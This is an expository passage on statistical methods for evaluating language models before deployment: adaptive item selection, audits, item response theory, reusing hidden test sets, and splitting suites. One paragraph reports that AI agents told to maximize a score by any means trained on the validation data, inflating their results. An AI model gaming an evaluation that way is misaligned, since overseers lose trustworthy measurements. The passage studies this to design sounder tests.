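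It also lost little power in the paper's tests on real leaderboards. With a single planned look halfway through, it certified about as many differences as the best conventional method, or more, on five of six benchmarks. Those results apply to rankings on the benchmark itself, with its items in random order. Knowing that only half the benchmark is left doesn't help when judging models on the wider range of tasks. The method also requires evaluators to fix the set of models in advance and not to choose items based on earlier answers.

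### When earlier answers determine the next item

That last restriction matters because a developer who sees the new model fail three questions about dates will want to add more like them. The extra items are useful for diagnosis, but they bias the average, as the extra coding questions did in the earlier example.

Suppose half the items in a pool are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Its true average is 70%. If the developer starts drawing four hard items for every easy one, the measured average falls to 58%. No adjustment for looking early removes this bias, because the test now estimates the average for a different mix of items from the pool's. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about adaptively chosen subsets in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation.

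The developer can correct the bias by weighting the answers if a computer draws each item with a known probability. In the example, hard items make up half the pool but 80% of the draws, so each answer to a hard item gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Each answer to an easy item gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 70% again.

In this case the weights make the variance nearly four times as large as with ordinary random draws, because a few easy items carry so much weight. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) presents a method that reduces this noise by predicting each answer from the records of earlier models and weighting only the prediction error. The method uses an e-process, so an evaluator can monitor the score continuously. The result remains valid even if the predictions are wrong.

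Even so, adaptive selection may not help much. In the example, with perfect predictions of 90% and 50%, uniform draws give a variance of 0.17 per item, and the best possible selection reduces it only to 0.16. Always drawing four hard items for every easy one raises it to 0.19. This is consistent with Hsu and Shekhar's observation that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. *CELEUS* (2026) also combines e-processes with easily obtained approximations of the results, in its case to reduce the number of labels an evaluator must collect.

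When a person picks the next item after reading a transcript, the selection probabilities are unknown, so the developer can't use them to correct the results. The developer can either leave those items out when judging average performance or test a different claim.

#### Testing for weak spots

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) takes the second option. Its auditor searches for a failure mode, a sizeable group of inputs on which the system scores below a set standard. In the paper's experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs to count.

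The audit tests two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it means that the audit has found a weakness. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set number of observations, so rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The null hypothesis is that the system scores at least 85% on every group, so the auditor can test it however they choose the group. If it is true, the evidence against it is not expected to grow in any group. For example, the auditor might compare a success rate of 70% with the standard of 85%. Each wrong answer then doubles the evidence (0.30/0.15), and each right answer multiplies it by 0.82 (0.70/0.85). At a 5% error rate, the auditor reports a failure mode when the evidence reaches 20, which takes about a dozen answers if the system is right only half the time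 in the chosen group. The auditor must draw items at random from the group, because hand-picking questions would find failures in almost any system.

Passing takes longer because evidence for a pass can only start accumulating once the search budget runs out. Until then, an auditor who has found nothing might still find something, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its own false-positive rate.

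The method was tested on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, using simulated answers. In some versions the simulated system was weak at chemistry, and in one it had no weakness. An auditor who knew where to look could detect the weakness with 15 to 25 answers. An adaptive auditor had to learn where to look as it went, but still detected the weakness more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. None of the methods reported a weakness when there was none.

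The fixed plans often passed a system that had a failure mode. Each pass was accurate as a record of the audit's result, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof that the system was sound. A pass supports that conclusion only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that existed.

A test on real data shows how an audit's result can differ from one based on an average. The system extracted information such as housing status and substance use from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the auditors' standard of 83%, but its agreement across 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and had the highest detection rate among the methods that were not given those categories in advance. For a deployment decision, such an audit can supplement a comparison of averages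 but cannot replace it, because the audit does not measure whether the new model is better than the old one.

#### Correcting with a model of item difficulty

Computerized exams for people have long chosen questions adaptively and still given comparable scores. They rely on item response theory, which treats each answer as the result of the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a common version of the formula:

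P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly. A correct answer to a hard item raises the estimate of θ more than a correct answer to an easy one, so two models can take different items and still be scored on the same scale.

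Li and colleagues estimated the item properties from the answers of more than 3,000 language models. Their adaptive test picks each item at random from the five most informative at the current estimate of θ, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items.

This correction relies on assumptions that random sampling does not need, usually including that a single ability explains a model's performance across the items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that this assumption fails badly for safety tests. Across eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single safety ability would hide a trade-off that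 matters to users.

Answers must also be independent of one another once ability is taken into account, and answers to items from a shared template may not be. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked both assumptions for a medical exam using answers from more than 40,000 medical students, and found that they held well. This supports the exam's scale but, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, does not show that language models have the same structure of abilities. Across 38 models, their adaptive test's results still had a correlation of 0.988 with those of the full exam, while using 1.3% of the questions.

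In a deployment decision, the assumption most likely to fail is that the item properties still apply to the new model. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones, the average error in the ability estimates rose from 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16. For example, if a developer has just trained a model to handle dates, date questions become easier for that model alone, and an adaptive test that still treats them as hard would overestimate its ability.

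The calibration can also be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more items than the human exams for which statisticians developed these methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. In AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that seemed to separate models best in one half kept only 28% of that apparent strength in the other. Statistically adjusting extreme values towards more typical ones raised this to 68%.

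Finally, ability differs from average accuracy. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, notes that two equally accurate models can receive different ability estimates if they miss different items. In one example from Li and colleagues, two models both scored 83.3%, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. A developer whose standard is an average gain would have to convert ability back into accuracy. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, that conversion was off by nearly 5 points on average even at the strictest stopping rule, which is too large an error when the decision depends on a gain of 5 or 7 points.

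## Reusing the same items after the model has been changed

The unseen-only rule uses up items. A developer who plans to rewrite a prompt 20 times, each time after reading the latest results, would need 20 sets of unseen items. An e-process doesn't help, since it protects against checking the results often but not against using them to redesign the model. Researchers have therefore tried to find safe ways to test successive versions on the same items. All their methods restrict what the developer learns from each test.

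### How a model overfits to items nobody has read

Developers can overfit to evaluation items even when the items are hidden. Suppose a server holds the 400 items and reports only a model's total score. A developer adds a line to the prompt, sees the score rise from 61.0% to 62.5%, which is six more correct answers, and keeps the line. If the gain was luck, the prompt now contains a line that only happened to suit these 400 items, and the developer's next change will build on it.

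An extreme case shows how much information about the answers can leak this way. Suppose every item is a yes-or-no question and the developer submits 100 sheets of random answers. The scores scatter around 50%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which brings the average sheet to 52%, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet would score about 65% on these items, or 79% if the developer started with 400 sheets, but the developer would still have to guess the answer to any new question.

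Blum and Hardt (2015) used a practical attack of this sort in *The Ladder* to test leaderboards, the public rankings in machine learning competitions. They note that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Few developers would carry out such an attack on purpose, but anyone who keeps whatever changes raise the score is doing the same thing more slowly.

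### Giving the developer less feedback

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a gatekeeping program called Thresholdout. The developer has a practice set to use in any way, and the program has a hidden set from the same population. When the developer submits a model, the program compares its average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it confirms only that they are close. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted to the practice set, and the program returns the hidden-set average with random noise added. (The paper's introduction names the practice-set average at this point, apparently by mistake, since the developer could calculate that without help.)

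The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item can affect the output. The number of models Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the developer doesn't overfit to the practice set too often.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, which the later methods rely on. If the developer has received only k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories of feedback. The hidden items affect the developer's choices only through these answers, so each history leads to one model. If a test errs with probability β on a model chosen without those items, it therefore errs with probability at most 2ᵏβ on the developer's final model. Ten answers allow 1,024 histories, so testing at a level of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, keeps the overall error probability to at most 5%.

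The Ladder applies this counting to a leaderboard. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the previous best by at least that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 5 points, the published score can change only about 20 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the items. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n items, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3).

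That bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it is far too wide for a small suite. With 400 items and 20 submissions, the formula allows an error of more than 40 points, even at the most favourable step size. The Ladder may do much better than its guarantee. On submissions from a real competition about photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, although there had been little overfitting in that competition.

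Thresholdout reduces statistical power in a different way, by adding noise to the results. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment by Gossmann and colleagues (2021), who repeatedly retrained five kinds of algorithm and tested every version on the same fairly small dataset. With ordinary reuse, the measured performance rose well above the true performance. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain. That uncertainty matters for a deployment decision, because noise as large as the sampling error would double the variance, which is equivalent to discarding half the items.

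### Recycling the error budget

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants to let manufacturers update the AI in medical devices, but good test data are expensive, so it has an interest in reusing them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included FDA scientists, presents methods for smaller datasets. The developer proposes one modification at a time and learns only whether it passed the test.

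Each test has two possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to a different next test, so 15 modifications create a tree of 32,767 possible tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among them. With an overall limit of 10%, each test would have a significance level of about 0.000003, which few real improvements could meet. Most of the permitted error is assigned to sequences of outcomes that never happen.

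Feng and colleagues save power by reusing parts of the error budget. Each possible test starts with a share of the budget, and when a test approves a modification, its share passes to the tests that come next. This is safe whether or not the approval was correct. If the modification was a real improvement, approving it was not an error, so the share is still unused. If it wasn't, a bad approval has already happened, and further mistakes cannot make "at least one bad approval" any more likely. The developer can also give larger shares to the more likely histories from the start.

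Successive versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, and two refinements make use of this. The first accounts for the correlation between the versions the developer has tested. In the second, the developer writes down in advance how they would update the model without looking at any results. The correction is smaller when the real versions stay closer to that plan.

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The starting model was already the best possible, so every modification was bad, and the developer tried 50 of them on the same 100 cases. When each was tested at the 10% level without correction, at least one bad modification was approved in 75% of runs. On average, the developer concluded that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02 when it had fallen by 0.025. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random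 patient with the condition than to one without it.) All the corrected methods kept the rate of bad approvals to 10%.

The second simulation had an honest developer, who retrained a model as new data arrived and tested up to 15 versions on 800 cases. On average, the developer got two modifications approved with Bonferroni, 4.5 with recycling, and 5 and 5.5 with the two refinements. The final AUC was 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with Bonferroni. The team repeated the exercise with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, using 500 admissions as the test set. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because most of the improvement came early.

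### REUSE: a share of the budget for every history

REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues designed for self-modifying AI systems, builds on the same counting argument. In each round, a program called the proposer suggests up to K modifications of the current system. REUSE runs the current system and the modified versions on the same hidden items, then either replaces the current system with one of the modified versions or rejects them all. The proposer receives only this decision and no other information about the hidden items, but it can use separate development data without restriction.

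The test counts only the items on which the two systems disagree. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of them on average, so the test compares its wins with tosses of a fair coin. If it wins 63 of 100 disagreements, the p-value is the probability of at least 63 heads in 100 tosses, which is 0.006.

In round t, after p promotions, each comparison receives this share of the overall error level α:

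δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways p promotions could have been distributed among the earlier rounds. The powers of K account for the candidates that could have won each promotion and the K candidates in the current round. The first two factors keep the sum of the shares at or below α, however long the process runs.

With one candidate per round and α = 0.05, four histories are possible by round 3: no promotion, a promotion in round 1 only, in round 2 only, or in both. REUSE allots 0.0021 to the test that follows the first history and 0.00035 to the test that follows each of the others. Because each possible test already has its share, there is a 95% probability that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

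Half of each share goes to the promotion test, and the other half goes to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. REUSE withholds this bound from the proposer during the search, but an auditor can read it afterwards.

A proposer can exploit even this little feedback if the threshold rises too slowly. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that adds a meaningless tweak to each real but small improvement. The improvement is too small to pass unless the tweak happens to raise the score on the hidden items, so every promotion reveals a lucky tweak. After enough promotions, the proposer submits all the lucky tweaks together, with no real improvement, and the combination passes. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow with the number of promotions at nearly the rate REUSE uses. Much of REUSE's strictness is therefore needed for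 the guarantee to hold against any proposer.

#### The experiment

The task was to predict the type of forest on a plot of land from tabular measurements such as elevation and soil. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine learning pipeline, for 200 rounds. Sun and colleagues ran each method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation items and 30 times with 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if the new system was no better than the old one on 50,000 further examples that no method used.

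| Promotion rule | Promotions, 2,000 items | Of which false | Final gain | Promotions, 10,000 items | Of which false | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if ahead | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points | 426 | 71 | 7.19 points |
| Each candidate tested at 0.05 | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points | 243 | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points | 194 | 0 | 6.90 points |
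| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points | 177 | 0 | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 items, promoting the best of eight led to 75 false promotions, and REUSE led to none. The two rules still had almost the same final gain, so the false promotions did little lasting harm here. They would matter more if each promotion meant a release to users. An ordinary test at the 5% level also prevented most of the false promotions, although it carries no guarantee when the proposer sees the scores.

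Plain Bonferroni did badly with 2,000 items because it tested every candidate at a threshold of 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. REUSE can test a single candidate in its first round at 0.00625, a threshold 200 times higher. With 10,000 items, Bonferroni did nearly as well as REUSE because real improvements were clear enough to pass the stricter threshold.

REUSE had another advantage that the table doesn't show. It first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it for testing only when it was clearly ahead on those examples. In a follow-up with 2,000 evaluation items, it consulted the items only about four times per run, so its budget stayed large. Sun and colleagues also tried a variant that tested one candidate in every round. The variant made no false promotions either, but it made only 30 promotions in total with 2,000 items and 100 with 10,000, fewer than Bonferroni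 in both cases. REUSE's good progress seems to come more from the screening than from how it divides the budget.

The test on the hidden items still prevented some false promotions. In ten runs with a deliberately weak screen based on 500 development examples, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no improvement. When Sun and colleagues removed the test and promoted every submission, six of the promotions were false.

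It is hard to know how far these results extend to language models, because the proposer could change only a few settings at a time and labelled examples were plentiful. A developer with 400 expert-written items is unlikely to have 20,000 more for screening. Sun and colleagues suggest trying coding agents and the further training of language models next.

### When reuse beats fresh batches

REUSE never runs out of items, but it demands larger gains as the rounds go by. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest true gain it can reliably detect:

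√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

Suppose a developer has n = 400 items, the two models disagree on a share d = 25% of them, each round tests one candidate, and the overall error level is 0.05. In round 1, the error level allowed for each test, δ, is 0.0125, and the detectable gain is 8.0 points. In round 20, after three promotions, C(19, 3) is 969, δ is 0.000000006, and the detectable gain is 15.7 points. δ has shrunk by a factor of about two million, but the detectable gain has only about doubled because it depends on δ through the square root of a logarithm.

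The formula is meant for very large samples, so it should be checked against the exact test. With 100 disagreements, a candidate must win 63 of them in round 1, a measured gain of 6.5 points, and 79 in round 20, a measured gain of 14.5 points. A candidate whose true gain equals the formula's value passes about three times in four in either round. The formula is therefore a good approximation even with only 400 items.

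The alternative is to divide the 400 items into 20 fresh batches of 20. The standard error in each batch is 11.2 points, so the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is a gain of 22 points. Correcting for 20 tests raises the threshold to 31 points, but the true gain cannot exceed 25 points if the two models disagree on only a quarter of the questions. Even these thresholds make small batches look better than they are, because an exact test at the 5% level cannot detect a gain with fewer than five disagreements, even if the new model wins them all, and 41% of batches would have fewer than five.

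The next table shows the measured gain a model needs to pass under each of the two approaches, for different numbers of tests, using the normal approximation and an overall error level of 0.05. The range for REUSE applies to the last test and depends on how many promotions came before it.

| Number of tests | Items in each fresh batch | Gain needed on a fresh batch | Gain needed when REUSE tests all 400 items |
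|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 6.9 points | 7.2 to 8.0 points |
| 3 | 133 | 9.2 points | 7.7 to 8.9 points |
| 5 | 80 | 13.0 points | 8.4 to 10.6 points |
| 10 | 40 | 20.4 points | 9.2 to 13.4 points |
| 20 | 20 | 31 points | 10.0 to 17.0 points |

For two tests, fresh batches are slightly better. From three tests on, reusing items can detect smaller gains than splitting them, and by ten tests splitting is impractical with a suite of this size. But gains of 10 points or more are rare between successive versions of a good model, so a developer with 400 items can't test 20 small changes reliably by either method. It would be better to try the changes on practice items and submit only a few of them for testing.

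With fresh batches, the developer can read every transcript after each test and use it to improve the model, which is a large advantage that the table leaves out. Under REUSE, nobody who works on the model may ever see an item, a score or a transcript from the suite, so a team that has already read failures on some items can't apply REUSE to them. The promotion test treats the items as independent. If they come in related groups, the developer could average the scores within each group and use REUSE's version for scores between 0 and 1, with the number of groups in place of the number of items.

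### How much overfitting happens in practice

The guarantees so far hold even against a developer who extracts everything possible from the feedback, but real developers seem to extract much less. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones. This points to a difference between the images as the main cause of the drop, because overfitting should have erased the lead of recent models tuned on the old sets. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

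AI agents have now repeated the experiment faster. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, from classifying images to training a small language model. The agents ran up to several hundred rounds per task and saw a score on the same validation set each round. Their scores on a separate hidden set kept pace with the validation scores throughout.

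Bertran and colleagues suspected that this was because good strategies are simple. To check, they had each strategy summarized in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation set. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original or beat it. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

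They also replaced the scores with a single bit showing only whether the agent's latest model was the best so far. On all eight tasks, the agents did as well as before or slightly better. This suggests that developers may lose little by not seeing scores, which is encouraging for methods like REUSE that withhold them.

However, when agents could open the validation data and had instructions to maximize the score by any means, many of them trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one.

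People also tune models on test sets, against textbook advice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, October 2026). For each of 40 combinations of benchmark and model design, they drew 30 sets of training settings at random and chose the best, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the average result by 0.1 to 2.8 points. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned on the test set, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the rankings.

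This is less reassuring for a deployment decision, because the developer may easily have tuned the new model on the suite, while the deployed model dates from before the suite existed. When Fregonara and colleagues compared models tuned on the test set with rivals tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 moved up the ranking. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the inflation averaged 1.8 points. A bias of that size would raise the false-pass rate of the 400-item test from 2.5% to about 11%.

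Random search is also a mild form of reuse, since no choice of settings depends on earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods which learn from each score could overfit more. The reassuring studies also mostly used large test sets. Those in Bertran and colleagues' experiments had at least 5,000 examples, and the bound they use on overfitting is much looser for smaller sets. After 50 rounds of one-bit feedback and seven improvements, it guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the truth with 5,000 examples, but only within about 17 points with 400.

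I take the evidence to mean that casually reusing a large benchmark has probably not misled a team about which model is better. The evidence gives much weaker support to a conclusion that depends on a difference of a few points on a few hundred items.

### Why scores by category weaken the protection

The overfitting may be mild because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best. Blum and Hardt suggested that by ignoring everything else, researchers behave as if a Ladder were filtering their feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) showed that this protection can fail when an evaluation reports several scores.

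A single score limits how many times a new model can set a record. Many more submissions can be best in some respect when coding, law and medicine are scored separately, because one model may be best for a user who cares mostly about coding and another for a user who weights all three equally. Each such submission reveals something about the hidden items.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how many items an evaluator needs in the worst case to report the best score accurately under any weighting of the categories. If the number of categories is fixed, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of categories also grows with that logarithm, the number of items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million would double the number of items needed in the first case and multiply it by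 about 32 in the second.

They then attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Their attacker submitted thousands of routers, which send each question to one of two language models at random, and combined them by majority vote, like the random answer sheets described earlier. One version of the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. The other published a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every one.

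When task scores were published, the attacker's final router came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when only overall records were published. The gap was widest on HELM Lite, at 99% compared with 1%. The attack needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a developer would make before a release, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But evaluation reports routinely break results down by category, and developers use the breakdown to decide what to fix next. A developer who plans to reuse a suite can avoid this risk by using it only for one decision about one average, and getting category scores from practice items.

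## How to split a suite before a deployment decision

The number of items a developer should leave unrun until the final verdict depends partly on what happens if the results are inconclusive. Some release rules block a model until its developer has shown that it is safe, and others allow its release unless someone has shown that it is dangerous.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Suppose a model is acceptable if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of prompts of a certain kind, and the reserve contains 200 such prompts. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the model can give at most 4 harmful answers. If the model is released unless the test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is above 5%, it can give up to 15. A model that gave 10 harmful answers would be released only under the second rule.

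The table compares a safe model, which fails on 2% of prompts, with a dangerous one, which fails on 8%.

| Items in the reserve | Must be shown safe: failures allowed | Safe model released | Cleared unless shown dangerous: failures allowed | Dangerous model released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 94% | 27 | 21% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% | 15 | 46% |
| 100 | 1 | 40% | 9 | 72% |

When the developer must show that a model is safe, a small reserve mostly hurts the developer, who loses good models or has to pay for more items. When the model can be released unless the test shows it is unsafe, a small reserve hurts the public, and a developer who wants to release a doubtful model gains by testing it on fewer items. With 200 items, the test has 80% power to detect a failure rate of about 9.5%, but with 100 items the rate has to be about 12% for the same power. Whoever sets the second kind of rule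 should therefore require a minimum reserve or make the developer report what the test could have missed.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) contains an argument of the second kind. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had not reached any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its thresholds for severely harmful abilities. Google DeepMind found no material increase in the new model's relevant abilities and concluded that it was unlikely to reach those levels either. But a test too weak to detect an increase would have given the same result. The company's alert thresholds are a partial safeguard. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the one for cyberattacks, so the company tested the new model further in that area.

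AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts the burden of proof on neither side. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that its overall grade should help non-experts answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" The top grade, Excellent, allows violations on up to 0.1% of prompts, or 12 of the 12,000 in the official test. If the prompts are independent, a system whose true violation rate is exactly 0.1% would get that grade about 58% of the time. A developer who had to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1% could have at most 6 violations. The benchmark also grades 12 hazard categories separately, on 1,000 prompts each. Even with no violations in a category, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be 0.3%.

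### The procedure

ICH's draft guideline lists what a sponsor should settle before an adaptive trial begins. ICH includes the number and timing of interim analyses, the rule expected to govern any change, the statistical methods, and the measures that protect the trial's integrity. A plan for an evaluation can follow the same pattern:

1. The developer writes down the standard, the burden of proof, the smallest gain that would justify a release, and the number of release attempts the suite must serve. These determine the size of the reserve.
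2. Someone who does not work on the model puts related items into groups and checks every item for errors.
3. A computer assigns whole groups at random to practice, interim and reserve sets, with the planned share of each subject in each set. It does this before any model has run any item.
4. The developer fixes the final test, including the passing threshold, the runs per item, the time limits and the scoring program.
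5. The developer lists what the interim results may change. If they change only the evaluation, the interim items can count through a combination test. If anyone alters the model, its prompt or its tools because of them, only the reserve counts.
6. A custodian outside the development team takes charge of the reserve and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that will no longer match if anyone edits the items or the answers.
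7. The custodian logs every access, with the date, the exact model version, the items run and everything that went back to the developer.
8. The developer states what will happen if the model fails and the team revises it.

The random assignment has to come first because even a small later adjustment can decide the result. Suppose someone moves 20 items from a 400-item reserve to the practice set because the new model got them wrong and the deployed model got them right. If the new model is truly no better than the deployed one, its average measured gain on the remaining 380 items rises from zero to 5.3 points. The threshold for 380 items is 5.0 points, so the new model would pass about half the time.

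The list of permitted changes can be broad. ICH recommends statistical methods that let a sponsor depart from the expected rule, for example when the higher of two doses has an unexpected safety problem. A developer needs the same freedom, since an interim transcript may reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to list. The final test can still be valid however the developer responds, if the reserve is still sealed. The developer does have to fix in advance which items count after each kind of response.

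The plan for failure also needs to state whether the limit on false passes applies to each attempt or to the whole series. If a developer can revise the model and retest it on a fresh reserve, with a 2.5% false-pass rate each time, a worthless upgrade will pass within three attempts in 7.3% of cases. Holding the whole series to 2.5% means testing each attempt at about 0.8%, which lowers power from 80% to 66% for a 400-item test meant to detect a 7-point gain. Either policy is defensible, but a developer who chooses after the first failure will be tempted to pick the more lenient one.

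### Three releases from 1,200 items

Suppose a developer has 1,200 unrelated items and expects to make three release decisions over the next year. Each decision compares a new model with the deployed one and must have a false-pass rate of at most 2.5%. The standard deviation of the per-item difference is 0.5, as before.

One plan is to divide the suite at random into three reserves of 400 items. Each decision uses a fresh reserve and the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors. After each decision, the developer may read every transcript and use it to improve the next model.

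The other plan keeps all 1,200 items together and reuses them. The custodian runs each new model and tells the developer only whether it passed. Following the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues, the custodian halves the significance level with each new decision, to 1.25% for the second and 0.625% for the third. The correction is milder than in REUSE because the number of decisions is fixed and the cap applies to each one separately.

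One compromise is to set aside 300 items for practice and reuse the other 900. The table shows the measured gain a model needs, and the power if its true gain is 5 points.

| Decision | Three fresh reserves of 400 | One reused reserve of 1,200 | 300 practice items and a reused reserve of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.9 points, 52% power | 2.8 points, 93% power | 3.3 points, 85% power |
| Second | 4.9 points, 52% power | 3.2 points, 89% power | 3.7 points, 78% power |
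| Third | 4.9 points, 52% power | 3.6 points, 83% power | 4.2 points, 69% power |

The reused reserve has more power in every comparison, because tripling the number of items raises power far more than the stricter threshold lowers it. Each fresh reserve would need about 860 items, or nearly 2,600 in all, to match the reused reserve's power at the third decision.

Failed attempts widen the gap. Three fresh reserves allow only three attempts, so if any model fails, the developer gets fewer than three releases. Even if every candidate is truly 7 points better, the chance that all three pass is only 0.8³, or 51%. The developer would need five reserves, or 2,000 items, for a 94% chance of three approvals. With the reused reserve, a fourth attempt only raises the threshold to 3.9 points, and a model that is 7 points better still passes 98% of the time.

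All of this depends on the custodian withholding the transcripts from the developer. Suppose someone shares the failures after the first decision, and the developer rewrites the prompt in a way that fixes 36 of the 1,200 items but improves nothing else. The measured gain then rises by 3 points on average, and the false-pass rate at the second decision rises from at most 1.25% to 44%. This would not happen if the second decision used a fresh reserve.

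A developer who can find a trustworthy custodian should probably choose the compromise, because a team with no practice items will be tempted to ask to see the hidden ones. If the developer has to hold the items in-house, where the people building the model can open the files, fresh reserves are safer, even though they give less statistical power.

### How real suites are divided

Benchmark owners rarely describe their splits as stages, so the last column of the table is an interpretation. "First test" means the first time a developer runs its models on the hidden items, before it can use any score on those items to guide the next model.

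| Evaluation | Hidden items | Who holds them | What the developer learns | Rule met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, official test | 12,000 prompts | MLCommons | Overall grade and 12 hazard grades | Item-wise separation for single prompts; unseen-only rule at the first test |
| AILuminate reserve, double-blind test | Number not published | MLCommons and AVERI | Published findings | Unseen-only rule |
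| FrontierMath, OpenAI's models | 50 problems planned, solutions only | Epoch AI | Scores, all 300 original questions and most solutions | Neither |
| FrontierMath, other developers' models | 326 problems | Epoch AI; OpenAI has a subset | Scores | Unseen-only rule at the first test |
| ARC Prize 2025, final ranking | 120 tasks | ARC Prize | Final score | Unseen-only rule |
| ARC-AGI-3, leaderboard for commercial models | 55 environments | ARC Prize | Overall score | Unseen-only rule at the first test |
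| Gemini 3.6 Flash, human red teaming | Not stated | A separate Google team | High-level findings | Neither shown |

#### AILuminate

Ghosh and colleagues drew the practice and official sets at random from one pool, with 12,000 prompts in each set. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says developers can keep using the practice test until their model is ready, then submit the model for the official test. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow only official results to appear in public. A developer also may not advertise a result after changing the model's system prompt, weights or safety features.

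That is close to the procedure above, with some gaps. Suppliers could write some prompts as variants of one original. Ghosh and colleagues describe drawing prompts but don't mention keeping variants together, so related prompts may have landed on both sides of the split. The suppliers had to submit their templates, so MLCommons has the information to group the variants.

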